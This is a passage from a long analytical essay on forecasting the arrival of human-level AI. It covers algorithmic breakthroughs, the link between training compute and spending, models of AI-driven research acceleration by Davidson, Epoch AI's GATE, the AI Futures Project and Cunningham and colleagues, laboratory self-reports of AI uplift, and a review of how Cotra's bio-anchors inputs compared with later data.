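A student who tried the design on a single chip for an afternoon would probably give up on it. A company with a million dollars could see that it was important, but would need a billion dollars to get the full benefit.

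Josephson argues that this makes large breakthroughs hard to find without a lot of compute. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can run small experiments and extrapolate, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though only a few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s. Both points seem right. Discovering the design in the table wouldn't cost $1.4 billion, since its advantage is already clear at 1e24 FLOP, but it would cost more than most universities spend on one experiment.

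The one-off rule also needs adjusting, because this kind of saving keeps growing after the discovery. If actual training compute grows 3.75-fold a year, the saving grows by 3.75^0.39, or about 1.7-fold a year. If the budget is frozen and only hardware improves, the saving grows about 1.2-fold a year. The breakthrough therefore produces a one-off gain plus an increase in G, and most of that increase disappears if spending stops rising.

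This growth causes the bias described earlier, where one old advance looks like a steady series of new ones. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of increasingly large models with the same mixture-of-experts design, a Transformer in which each token passes through only part of the network. These models appear to become 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but don't improve at all compared with ordinary Transformers. Forethought, using the first version of the paper, calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if runs had stayed at 1e18 FLOP.

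A freeze on budgets could therefore make breakthroughs smaller and harder to notice. Forethought adds that a future discovery could instead save more compute than any earlier one, if very large runs make new kinds of methods worthwhile.

### How little computation people need

One reason to think large savings remain is that people learn with much less computation than machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put the difference at very roughly 100,000-fold. They compare Cotra's unadjusted estimate of 1e24 FLOP for a human lifetime with the 1e29 FLOP they project for training GPT-6, supposing that GPT-6 would be as capable as a person.

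They also doubt that the brain is the limit. A computer can use the same parameters in many parts of a network, which a brain can't do. If the best balance between size and data is the same for brains as for language models, a brain would ideally learn from about 10,000 times more data than anyone encounters in a lifetime.

At G = 10, a 100,000-fold cut in the compute required would bring the arrival date forward by up to five years. A system that needed 1e29 FLOP would then need 1e24, which costs $1.4 million at the rental price above. Thousands of organizations could pay for that, so human-level AI would arrive as soon as the breakthrough was discovered.

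The 100,000-fold figure is very uncertain because it is a projection divided by a rough estimate of how much computation the brain does. If a training run of 5e26 FLOP turned out to be enough for human-level AI, the gap would be 500-fold. The 100,000-fold figure also leaves out Cotra's thousandfold adjustment to the lifetime estimate, which would shrink it to 100-fold.

Even a reliable ratio wouldn't help much in estimating the date. It would show that a method that needs less computation exists, but researchers have always known that children learn from limited experience, and knowing this hasn't enabled them to build a machine that does the same.

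### Yudkowsky's case against extrapolation

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) uses imaginary conversations with forecasters from 1988 onwards to argue against predicting AI's arrival date from compute. In Yudkowsky's account, the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know, and how much hardware human-level AI needs at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available hardware on a graph, but they have no good way to measure knowledge and know almost nothing about how it changes the amount of hardware needed.

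Cotra's model allows for better algorithms by halving the required compute every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that developers will find "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way", rather than a more efficient way to carry out the training run she imagines. Since knowledge accumulates and is rarely lost, he expects the cheapest known route to keep getting cheaper, so a forecast based on today's methods will tend to be too late.

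Yudkowsky proposes testing against history the claim that compute requirements halve every two or three years. If it were true, a language model built with pre-Transformer methods should have been able to match GPT-2, from 2019, with only about twice the compute. Yudkowsky plainly doubts this, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him. If the Transformer reduced the compute needed 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, the older model would have needed far more than twice GPT-2's compute.

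The same experiments give less support to his broader claim. The Transformer was a very different design from the LSTM, yet a compute multiplier that varies with the size of the training run describes the change reasonably well. A new approach doesn't necessarily make effective compute meaningless as a measure, though it can make forecasts of it badly wrong.

Yudkowsky mentioned mixture-of-experts models as an example of a possible new approach, but doubted that they would lead anywhere. Leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 now use them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that they reduce the compute needed about twofold, and Forethought cites two other studies that found 7-fold and 20-fold reductions. These gains are useful, but forecasters could count them as part of the trend.

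In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander replies that nothing like the shift Yudkowsky predicted had happened by 2026. Scaling laws had mostly held, and measures of progress had mostly changed predictably. The only sharp change Alexander finds since Cotra's report is the faster growth in time horizons from around 2024, when models began to reason at length, and he considers it too small to count. Someone else could reasonably call reasoning models a new paradigm, because nobody had agreed on a definition in advance.

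Six years without a breakthrough is also weak evidence against a future one. If the chance of a breakthrough were 10% a year, a six-year period would have none 53% of the time.

Yudkowsky expects human-level AI before 2050 whether or not it requires a new paradigm. He argues that either deep learning succeeds fairly soon or researchers have three decades to find something better. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically right, and that deep learning succeeded sooner than Cotra expected.

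### A 10% chance every year

Nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, so a forecaster has to treat it as a matter of chance. Suppose human-level AI is six orders of magnitude away and the gap shrinks by one each year, so it arrives in six years without a breakthrough. Suppose also that each year brings a 10% chance of a discovery that cuts the requirement 1,000-fold, and that this can happen only once.

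There are three possible outcomes:

- Someone makes the discovery within three years (27%). Human-level AI then arrives at the three-year mark, because the other three orders of magnitude still take that long to close.
- The discovery comes between the third and sixth years (20%). By then the gap is smaller than the cut, so human-level AI arrives as soon as someone makes the discovery.
- Nobody makes the discovery in time (53%), and the wait is six years.

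The average wait is 4.9 years. The median is still six, because a six-year wait is slightly more likely than all the shorter ones combined. The table shows how the wait depends on the yearly chance.

| Yearly chance of a 1,000-fold cut | Chance of arrival within three years | Average wait (years) | Median wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 14% | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 27% | 4.9 | 6.0 |
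| 20% | 49% | 4.1 | 3.1 |

The median doesn't move until the yearly chance of a breakthrough reaches about 11%, and then it falls quickly. Two forecasters who nearly agree on that chance could therefore publish medians more than a year apart, while one who puts it at 10% could publish the same median as one who ignores breakthroughs. The chance of arrival within three years is more informative here than the median.

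The 10% is an invented number, though it is roughly consistent with one major change of design between 2012 and 2023. The Transformer's saving was 77-fold when it arrived. With a cut of that size, the model gives an average wait of 5.2 years for human-level AI and a minimum of 4.1 years.

A bigger problem is that a forecaster who takes the tenfold growth rate from past data and adds a separate chance of breakthroughs counts breakthroughs twice. The threefold yearly improvement in algorithms comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, so it already includes the gain from the Transformer, spread over the whole period.

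To correct this, the forecaster can subtract the expected gain from breakthroughs from the trend. A 10% chance each year of gaining three orders of magnitude adds an average of 0.3 orders a year, which is a factor of two. Removing it lowers G from 10 to 5. The gap now takes 8.6 years to close without a discovery (a 40% chance) and 4.3 years with an early one (a 36% chance). The average wait is 6.5 years.

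That is slightly later than the original six-year forecast, which included no separate breakthroughs. If future breakthroughs are about as large and as frequent as past ones, they make the date more uncertain but don't bring it forward on average. To justify an earlier date, a forecaster needs a reason to expect larger or more frequent breakthroughs than before.

### Whether cheaper training means less spending

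These calculations assume that a breakthrough doesn't affect the budget. But when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, many commentators concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. DeepSeek had built R1 on its earlier model V3, which performed at least as well as the largest Llama 3 model with about a tenth of the training compute. Josephson gives the final training runs as 2.8 million chip-hours for V3 and 30.8 million, on more powerful chips, for Llama. At $2 an hour, that is about $6 million against $62 million.

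Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered with the Jevons paradox: using a resource more efficiently sometimes increases total consumption of it. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* agrees with his conclusion but not his argument, because the paradox holds only in some markets. More efficient use of water has often increased consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved drivers money. Whether the paradox holds for AI depends on how readily businesses replace other things, especially human labour, with AI when it gets cheaper.

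Economists express this as an elasticity, ε. While AI is a small part of the economy, a k-fold fall in its price multiplies spending on it by roughly k^(ε − 1). If training budgets change in proportion, the developer's effective compute rises by k × k^(ε − 1), which is k^ε, and the one-off rule becomes

**years gained = ε × log(k) / log(G)**

If ε is 1.5, a tenfold cut at G = 10 roughly triples spending and brings the date forward by a year and a half. If ε is 0.5, the same cut reduces spending to about a third but still brings the date forward by half a year. A cheaper method therefore brings human-level AI closer even if it lowers spending, as long as ε is above zero. The gain from higher spending would take longer to appear, because data centres and chip factories take years to build.

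Epoch AI expects spending to rise. If a method also works in larger training runs, each extra dollar buys a better model than before, so large runs become more attractive. DeepSeek's main changes to V3's design seem to be of this kind. Distillation mostly helps other developers catch up, so it gives the leading developer less reason to spend more.

Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era, while algorithms were improving quickly. This shows that better algorithms don't always reduce spending, but it only suggests that they caused the increase. The rise in spending after R1 is also only suggestive, because spending was already growing fast before DeepSeek released the model.

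The effect can reverse, as it did with ordinary computers. The cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computing infrastructure rose to about 1% of GDP by 2000, then shrank relative to the economy, possibly because most customers had the machines they needed. Epoch AI thinks AI could avoid this if it learns to do most human work. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, while spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6% in early 2025, so it could rise a hundredfold before it matched the wage bill.

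That depends on AI continuing to become useful for new kinds of work. If budgets have stopped growing because customers don't want much more AI, ε is probably below one. With ε at 0.5 and G at 4.5, a tenfold cut brings the date forward by about nine months, half of what the first table gives for a frozen budget.

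## What happens when AI pays for and speeds up its own development

The formula for the arrival date uses a constant growth rate, G. But G depends on how much money developers have and how quickly researchers find better methods, and AI can change both. Useful AI earns revenue, which pays for more compute to build better AI. AI can also do research that improves the algorithms and chips used to build the next generation. A forecast with a fixed G leaves out both feedback loops, as does Whitfill and colleagues' model of a compute slowdown.

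### Revenue that pays for compute

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors use an estimate that ten times the effective compute raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 15 points. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain. If better AI caused all of that growth, ten times the effective compute would bring in ten times the revenue, enough to buy another tenfold increase in compute. Compute could then keep growing exponentially without new investors or cheaper chips.

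That is probably too generous, since some of the revenue came from businesses learning to use AI that they could already buy. The loop is also slow, because data centres take years to build and neighbours can stop them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

A similar loop could run through the whole economy, with AI raising output and some of the extra output going into chips. There is little sign of this yet. The same paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

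### Davidson's model

The best-known forecast to include both loops is Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). It extends Cotra's method by simulating how spending, hardware and algorithms change as AI takes over more work. Davidson used the simulation to estimate how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them.

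His best guess is that full automation requires 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He assumes that full automation needs about ten times as much compute as Cotra's transformative AI.

The next input is the gap in training compute between the 20% and 100% milestones. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that the gap might be two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller gap. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher, so a brain ten times as large might add 120 points, which seems more than enough. A model ten times as large needs about a hundred times the training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. Davidson calls the extrapolation from brains heroic. He settles on four orders of magnitude, which puts the 20% milestone at 1e32 FLOP, but considers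 anything from one to eight plausible.

He then estimates how quickly developers would cross the gap without help from AI. In the model, investors "wake up" to AI's value when it can do about 6% of tasks. From then on, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap, and total spending on chips doubles about every three years. Each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, or five doublings of hardware price-performance. In a simplified version, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap takes eight years.

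Finally, Davidson counts the research AI can do before it can do every task. If AI takes over half of the tasks in a research project, the people who did them can move to the other half, which alone doubles output. AI can also do far more of its own half than people did, although the remaining human tasks limit how much this helps. His formulas give the following ranges, where x is the share of tasks that AI does.

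| Share of tasks automated | Least gain, 1/(1 − x) | Greatest gain, 1/(1 − x)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

The exponent of three comes from his guess about how much the human tasks slow down the rest. These are immediate gains, and they shrink later as the easier discoveries run out.

With Davidson's best-guess inputs, crossing the gap in the full model takes about twelve years without automation and five with it. In 10,000 simulations he ran with varied inputs, the median time was three years, partly because the typical gap was smaller and partly because AI research might be easier to automate than other work. The median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, with a 10% chance before 2030 and a 20% chance after 2070. Cotra's method gives 2053 for the same distribution of required compute.

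If full automation in the model needs 1e36 FLOP, a gap of four orders of magnitude means that AI can do 20% of tasks at 1e32 FLOP, while a gap of two delays that until 1e34. The wider gap makes the transition slower but brings full automation sooner, because partly capable AI has longer to help.

Feedback from AI brings Davidson's best-guess date forward by about six years, but that figure depends on many guesses. The model also leaves out the supply of data and assumes that companies put new AI to work immediately. Both simplifications probably make the date too early.

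### Investment that looks ahead

In Davidson's model, investment speeds up when AI passes a threshold that he chose. Scott Alexander writes on his blog Astral Codex Ten that Davidson expects this "wake-up" around 2034, which Alexander calls much too conservative. Spending rose sharply long before then.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) replaces the threshold with an imaginary planner who runs the world economy and chooses how much to consume now and how much to invest in chips, factories, data centres, research and ordinary equipment. The planner maximizes the total value of present and future consumption, giving future consumption less weight. If automating work will bring large enough returns, the planner invests heavily before AI earns much.

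Investment produces effective compute, which determines how many tasks AI can do. Automating those tasks raises output, which leaves more to invest. The model makes rapid expansion more expensive so that the planner doesn't build everything at once. With median inputs, the model's estimate for the arrival of human-level AI is 2034.

In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how much compute is needed for automation, which no real investor knows. In an optional setting, the planner is uncertain and updates its beliefs as results come in. Uncertainty usually reduces investment. Another setting lowers research spending to reflect that a company can't capture all the benefits of its discoveries.

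A single planner is still a poor model of several competing companies. Competitors may build more than a planner would because each fears losing customers, or less if lenders refuse to wait for returns. *GATE* is therefore better at showing why spending can run ahead of revenue than at predicting how far.

### When research speeds itself up

More money speeds up progress only until it runs into the limits on chips and electricity. Research can in principle keep speeding itself up on the same chips. Whether it does so depends on an equation that economists also use for other technologies:

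**dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ**

A is algorithmic efficiency, as in the slowdown model, but R covers all research effort, not just experimental compute. The exponent λ again measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder to make. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research. If effort doubles and stays doubled, algorithms eventually become 2^r times as efficient as they would otherwise have been.

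Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises if r is above one and falls if r is below one.

The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Return to research, r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for all five |
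|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 192 months | 31 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 24 months | 7.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 10 months | 7 months | 3.9 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 3 months | 2.8 years |

If r is 1.25, as Davidson estimates, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, while at 0.8 each takes 19% more. Nobody has measured r well enough to say whether it is above or below 1.

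The equation can't hold forever when r is above one. At r = 2, it predicts infinitely good algorithms after 3.4 years, so some limit would have to stop the process before then. A method may also reach a point where it can't be improved further. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip uses half of the chip's capacity, it can improve only twofold.

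Progress can also fade because AI improves only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a thousand and can't improve the other, the total falls by slightly less than half. Progress would be very fast for a while and then almost stop.

### A hundred million researchers

Astral Codex Ten quotes a calculation of how quickly AI might double the efficiency of algorithms. It starts from the assumption that 20,000 people now need two years for a doubling, or 40,000 researcher-years. If a doubling is a hundred times harder by the time human-level AI arrives, it will take 4 million researcher-years. If training that AI takes 1e32 FLOP over four months, a tenth of the computers used for training could then run about 100 million copies of it. Dividing 4 million researcher-years by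 100 million copies gives about two weeks, which is rounded up to a month in the calculation.

The division overstates the speedup because 100 million workers can't split a project perfectly. Many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and workers duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent λ accounts for this. The AI workforce is 5,000 times as large as the human one, but if λ is 0.5, it works only about 70 times as fast. The human team would take 200 years to make the discovery, so the AI team would take almost three years. Davidson ranks this penalty as the third most important input for the speed of the transition, after required compute and the size of the gap.

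Researchers also need computers for their experiments. The usual way to model this is to combine research labour and experimental compute in one formula:

**research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

The parameter ρ describes how well compute and labour can replace each other. In the next table, compute stays fixed while labour increases. The equal weights are for illustration.

| How well labour replaces compute | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
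|---|---|---|---|
| Well (ρ = 0.5) | 4.3-fold effort | 266-fold | no limit |
| Moderately (ρ close to 0) | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | no limit |
| Poorly (ρ = −0.5) | 2.3-fold | 3.8-fold | 4-fold |

Davidson sets the parameter for how easily some tasks can replace others at −0.5, based on loosely comparable parts of the economy. If that value also holds for AI research, a hundred million AI researchers, 5,000 times the present staff, would raise research effort only about 3.9-fold.

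People who expect a severe compute bottleneck can point out that OpenAI's experiments used far more compute in 2024 than its final training runs did. Some methods, like the Transformer, also show most of their value only in large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. Automated research would then produce good ideas that nobody could use until more chips arrived.

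The reply is that AI researchers would work differently from people. They could choose experiments more carefully, stop bad runs earlier and move to questions that need less compute. Research may use so much compute today partly because good researchers are scarce. This is plausible, but it depends on AI having better judgement than the people it replaces, as well as working faster.

Existing data can't settle the dispute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who co-wrote the paper, tried to estimate how well labour replaces compute by comparing the prices of the two, but their results were inconclusive. The paper suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

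Davidson estimates that chip research has had much higher returns than software research, but a new chip design adds no compute until factories make the chips. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

### Time horizons and research taste

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, estimates required compute from METR's time horizons instead of from the brain. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They judge how long a task AI must complete before it can replace a company's programmers, then use the growth of horizons to estimate how much effective compute this takes. The model allows for slower growth in chips and staff, for help from AI along the way, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

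Replacing programmers speeds up experiments, but somebody still has to decide which ones to run. In the model, this skill is called research taste, and it covers choosing a direction, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Lifland estimates that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a typical researcher. The model's estimate of how quickly AI will improve at this is based on how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other skills.

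Once AI has replaced the researchers too, its research taste may improve fast enough to keep progress accelerating. In the December version with Lifland's central inputs, taste improved too slowly to do this. With better taste alone, each doubling of research speed took about 20% longer than the one before, although the doublings got shorter in 38% of his simulations. Growing compute can still keep progress going when better taste isn't enough.

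AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts for AI milestones earlier. One milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier.

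Several assumptions had changed. METR had published a revised set of horizons, and new models had continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo, who lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need at 80% reliability from three years of work to one.

Of Kokotajlo's changes, the shorter doubling time matters most in a simple extrapolation. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes in November 2025. Reaching three years of work takes 13.7 doublings, or until early 2032 at 5.5 months each. Shortening the doubling time to four months brings that date forward by about 21 months, and lowering the target to one year of work brings it forward by another six, to late 2029. The full model gives an earlier date because it also lets growth speed up.

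The weak point of forecasts based on time horizons is that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at twofold and expects an automated coder when it reaches about twentyfold. He assumes that uplift minus one, which is 1 now and would be 19 then, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, which gives a date of about May 2028.

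If the current uplift is only 1.2-fold, the same calculation gives May 2029. A large disagreement about how useful AI is today therefore changes the date by only a year, as long as the doubling time is right. The combined forecasts came out slightly earlier than in the spring. They assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows, not slowed by pauses or regulation.

### What the laboratories say about themselves

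Most of the evidence on how much AI already helps comes from the companies that sell it. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding program, Claude Code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that people used to copy short snippets out of a chatbot, and that agents now write and edit whole files.

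Anthropic and OpenAI have reported several other measures, all of them unaudited:

| Company | Self-reported measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Staff's own estimate of their productivity gain | About 4-fold with Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic | How often Claude beat people at choosing the next research step | 50% for models from 2025, 64% in April 2026 |
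| OpenAI | Share of research compute used to run AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months, as of July 2026 |

Willison (2026) describes another OpenAI chart, which shows the cost of the median researcher's AI use rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day by late August. He guesses that the steepest rise came when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself improves. A company can write eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and code that takes less effort to write may be less valuable. People also misjudge their own productivity. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI, although they thought it had sped them up. Technical workers in a later METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, much less than Anthropic's staff reported. The spending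 figures are more convincing, because a company has less reason to deceive itself about what it buys, but they reflect OpenAI's expectations of AI research rather than its results.

### Below the threshold, for now

The term "recursive self-improvement" has caused some confusion here. As METR (2026) explains, some people use it for any feedback from AI to its own development, and others only for AI that improves itself without people. Cunningham and colleagues ask a narrower question: would progress keep speeding up if staff and compute stopped growing? It would if the following product is greater than one:

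**return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress**

The return to research is assumed to be one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year. A unit of algorithmic progress is a factor of e, about 2.7, which corresponds to 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%.

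Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If Anthropic's research became four times as productive over that period, each point added about 9% to its productivity. The product is then roughly 0.56, so the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If productivity only doubled, the gain at the top of METR's survey, each point added only about 4%.

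The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Epoch AI's combined benchmarks suggest, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% to a little over 9%. If algorithms improve tenfold, as Ho guesses, it falls to about 7%, and Anthropic would already have passed it if its staff's estimate were right. Both the tenfold guess and the staff's estimate are optimistic, though not absurd.

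A second check suggests the opposite. Companies tend to spend more on whatever contributes more, so AI's share of the research budget indicates how much it contributes. Older estimates suggest that one more index point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. On those estimates, running AI would have to take at least half of all research spending to reach the threshold. No laboratory publishes this share, but $600 a day per researcher is only about $150,000 a year, probably well below the cost of that person's salary and experiments.

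The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising, because a model that can finish a whole experiment is much more useful than one that can finish most of it. METR says that the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. With a product of 0.56, a laboratory that doubled its staff and experiments would eventually have algorithms 4.8 times as efficient, compared with twice as efficient without the loop. With METR's twofold productivity gain, the algorithms would be about 2.6 times as efficient.

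How much this changes the arrival date depends on how far away human-level AI is. If the loop raises algorithmic progress from threefold to sixfold a year while compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it shortens the wait by less than a year for a gap of four orders of magnitude. For a gap of ten orders, the wait falls from 9.7 years to 7.5, and AI would have much longer to strengthen the loop.

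## How past estimates compare with what happened

Cotra finished her report in 2020, so we can now compare several of its inputs with later data. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that her model gave an 8% chance that someone could afford the required training run by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra said in a 2021 interview that she used affordability as a proxy for arrival, and that the real date could be earlier or later.

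### Spending, hardware and algorithms

Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion at 4e17 FLOP per dollar, which implies a run of 4e26 FLOP. By the earlier calculation, GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, took about 2.5e26 FLOP and cost around $350 million. Her forecast of raw compute, made five years ahead, was therefore within a factor of two. She overestimated the budget almost threefold but underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy, so the errors partly cancelled.

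Her growth rates for the years after 2025 look much worse. The table compares them with the trends that Genewein and colleagues multiply together. The last column shows each trend's share of the shortfall, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Input | Cotra's yearly growth from 2025 | Observed trend | Share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4-fold | 2.5-fold | 37% |
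| Compute per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold | 8% |
| Algorithms | 1.3-fold (range 1.2 to 1.4) | 3-fold | 55% |
| All three | 2.4-fold | 11.25-fold | |

Cotra assumed that spending would double every two years until about 2040, then grow more slowly as it approached 1% of GDP. The observed spending trend is based mostly on data from before 2025, so her assumption could still prove right if growth slows, but OpenAI's compute budget tripled in 2026.

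The table leaves out the length of training runs because Cotra's spending figure already accounts for it. She priced training at rental rates, and a longer run costs more to rent. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* instead counts run length as something she ignored.

Cotra's largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She started from Hernandez and Brown's study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months, and lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but cannot yet measure progress towards transformative AI. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Lengthening the halving time made the estimate worse, though even 16 months would have been far too long.

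How wrong she was depends on what counts as an algorithm. Byrnes's estimate for the learning algorithm alone, about 30% a year, is almost the same as hers. The threefold rate also includes better data and the switch to Transformers, and a forecast of when training becomes affordable should include both.

### 3.6-fold or 2.5-fold

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. He drew on work by John Crox, who reran Davidson's model in 2025 with newer figures from Epoch AI. But Crox puts growth in the original model at about 2.5-fold a year and observed growth at about 12-fold.

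The 3.6 looks like a mistake. Alexander first gives it as the observed growth in physical compute, which he multiplies by threefold algorithmic progress to get 10.7. He then gives the same number as the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected in effective compute. Their inputs fit 2.5 better. In Davidson's model, the share of world output spent on chips grows 19% a year, the share of chips used for the largest training run grows 55%, and world output grows 3%. Physical compute therefore grows 1.9-fold, and algorithms improve a little over 1.2-fold. Together these give about 2.3-fold growth, and slow gains in hardware account for the rest of the 2.5.

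The two figures for observed growth are much closer. Crox starts from an estimate that physical compute grows four- to fivefold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in Alexander's account.

Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and human-level AI in Cotra's model at about twelve orders of magnitude. The next table shows how long closing that gap would take at each rate.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross twelve orders | Arrival, starting in 2020 |
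|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (expected, according to Crox) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (expected, according to Alexander) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold (observed, according to Alexander) | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold (observed, according to Crox) | 11 | 2031 |

The first row matches Cotra's median, which is another reason to prefer 2.5. The match is partly luck, because growth in her model is faster before 2025 and slower after 2040.

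Alexander also says correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. With threefold algorithmic progress and her other growth rates unchanged, the twelve orders of magnitude take 16 years, which moves arrival to 2036. That removes most of the error, but her low figure for spending growth still adds about four years.

### What moved Davidson's date to 2030

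With its default settings, the interactive version of Davidson's model gave a date of about 2040 for AI that could do all the work people did in 2020. Crox made two changes.

The first was to use Epoch AI's growth rates for compute and algorithms. On its own, this moved the date to late 2034.

The second change lowered the compute required for full automation from 1e36 FLOP to 2e32, with both figures assuming 2022 algorithms. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024, such as o1, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he estimated their effective training compute at 1e27 FLOP. Davidson had guessed that going from 1% of tasks to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more compute. Starting from 2.5%, a little over five remain, which raises 1e27 to 2e32. This change alone moved the date to 2032.

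With both changes, the model's estimate was late 2028. Together the changes shifted the date by eleven years, less than the thirteen years from adding their separate effects of five and eight, because each order of magnitude takes less time to cross when growth is faster. Crox's headline date of about 2030 is an average over scenarios that range from 2026 to 2035, most of which include some slowdown in compute.

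Alexander says that Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's numbers into the model, but those numbers account for less than half of the change. The rest depends on the 2.5%, which is Crox's judgement of how much research AI could already do in 2024, and he considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible. The measured growth rates support a date in the mid-2030s. The case for 2030 or earlier also requires Crox's judgement to be right.

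His slowest scenario already seems to underestimate spending. In it, a developer in the mid-2030s trains its best models in data centres that cost about $15 billion. OpenAI owned or rented compute worth more than that in 2025, although it didn't use all of it for one training run.

### The tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on catastrophic risks. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. Several questions were close enough to the inputs of Cotra's model for Hadshar to put the answers into it.

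| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters (90% range) | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 ($10–70 million) | About $350 million (GPT-4.5) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years (6.7–11.2) | 9 months |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years (2.6–7.5) | 1.7 years |
| Time for required compute to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years (1.5–3.4) | 8 months |

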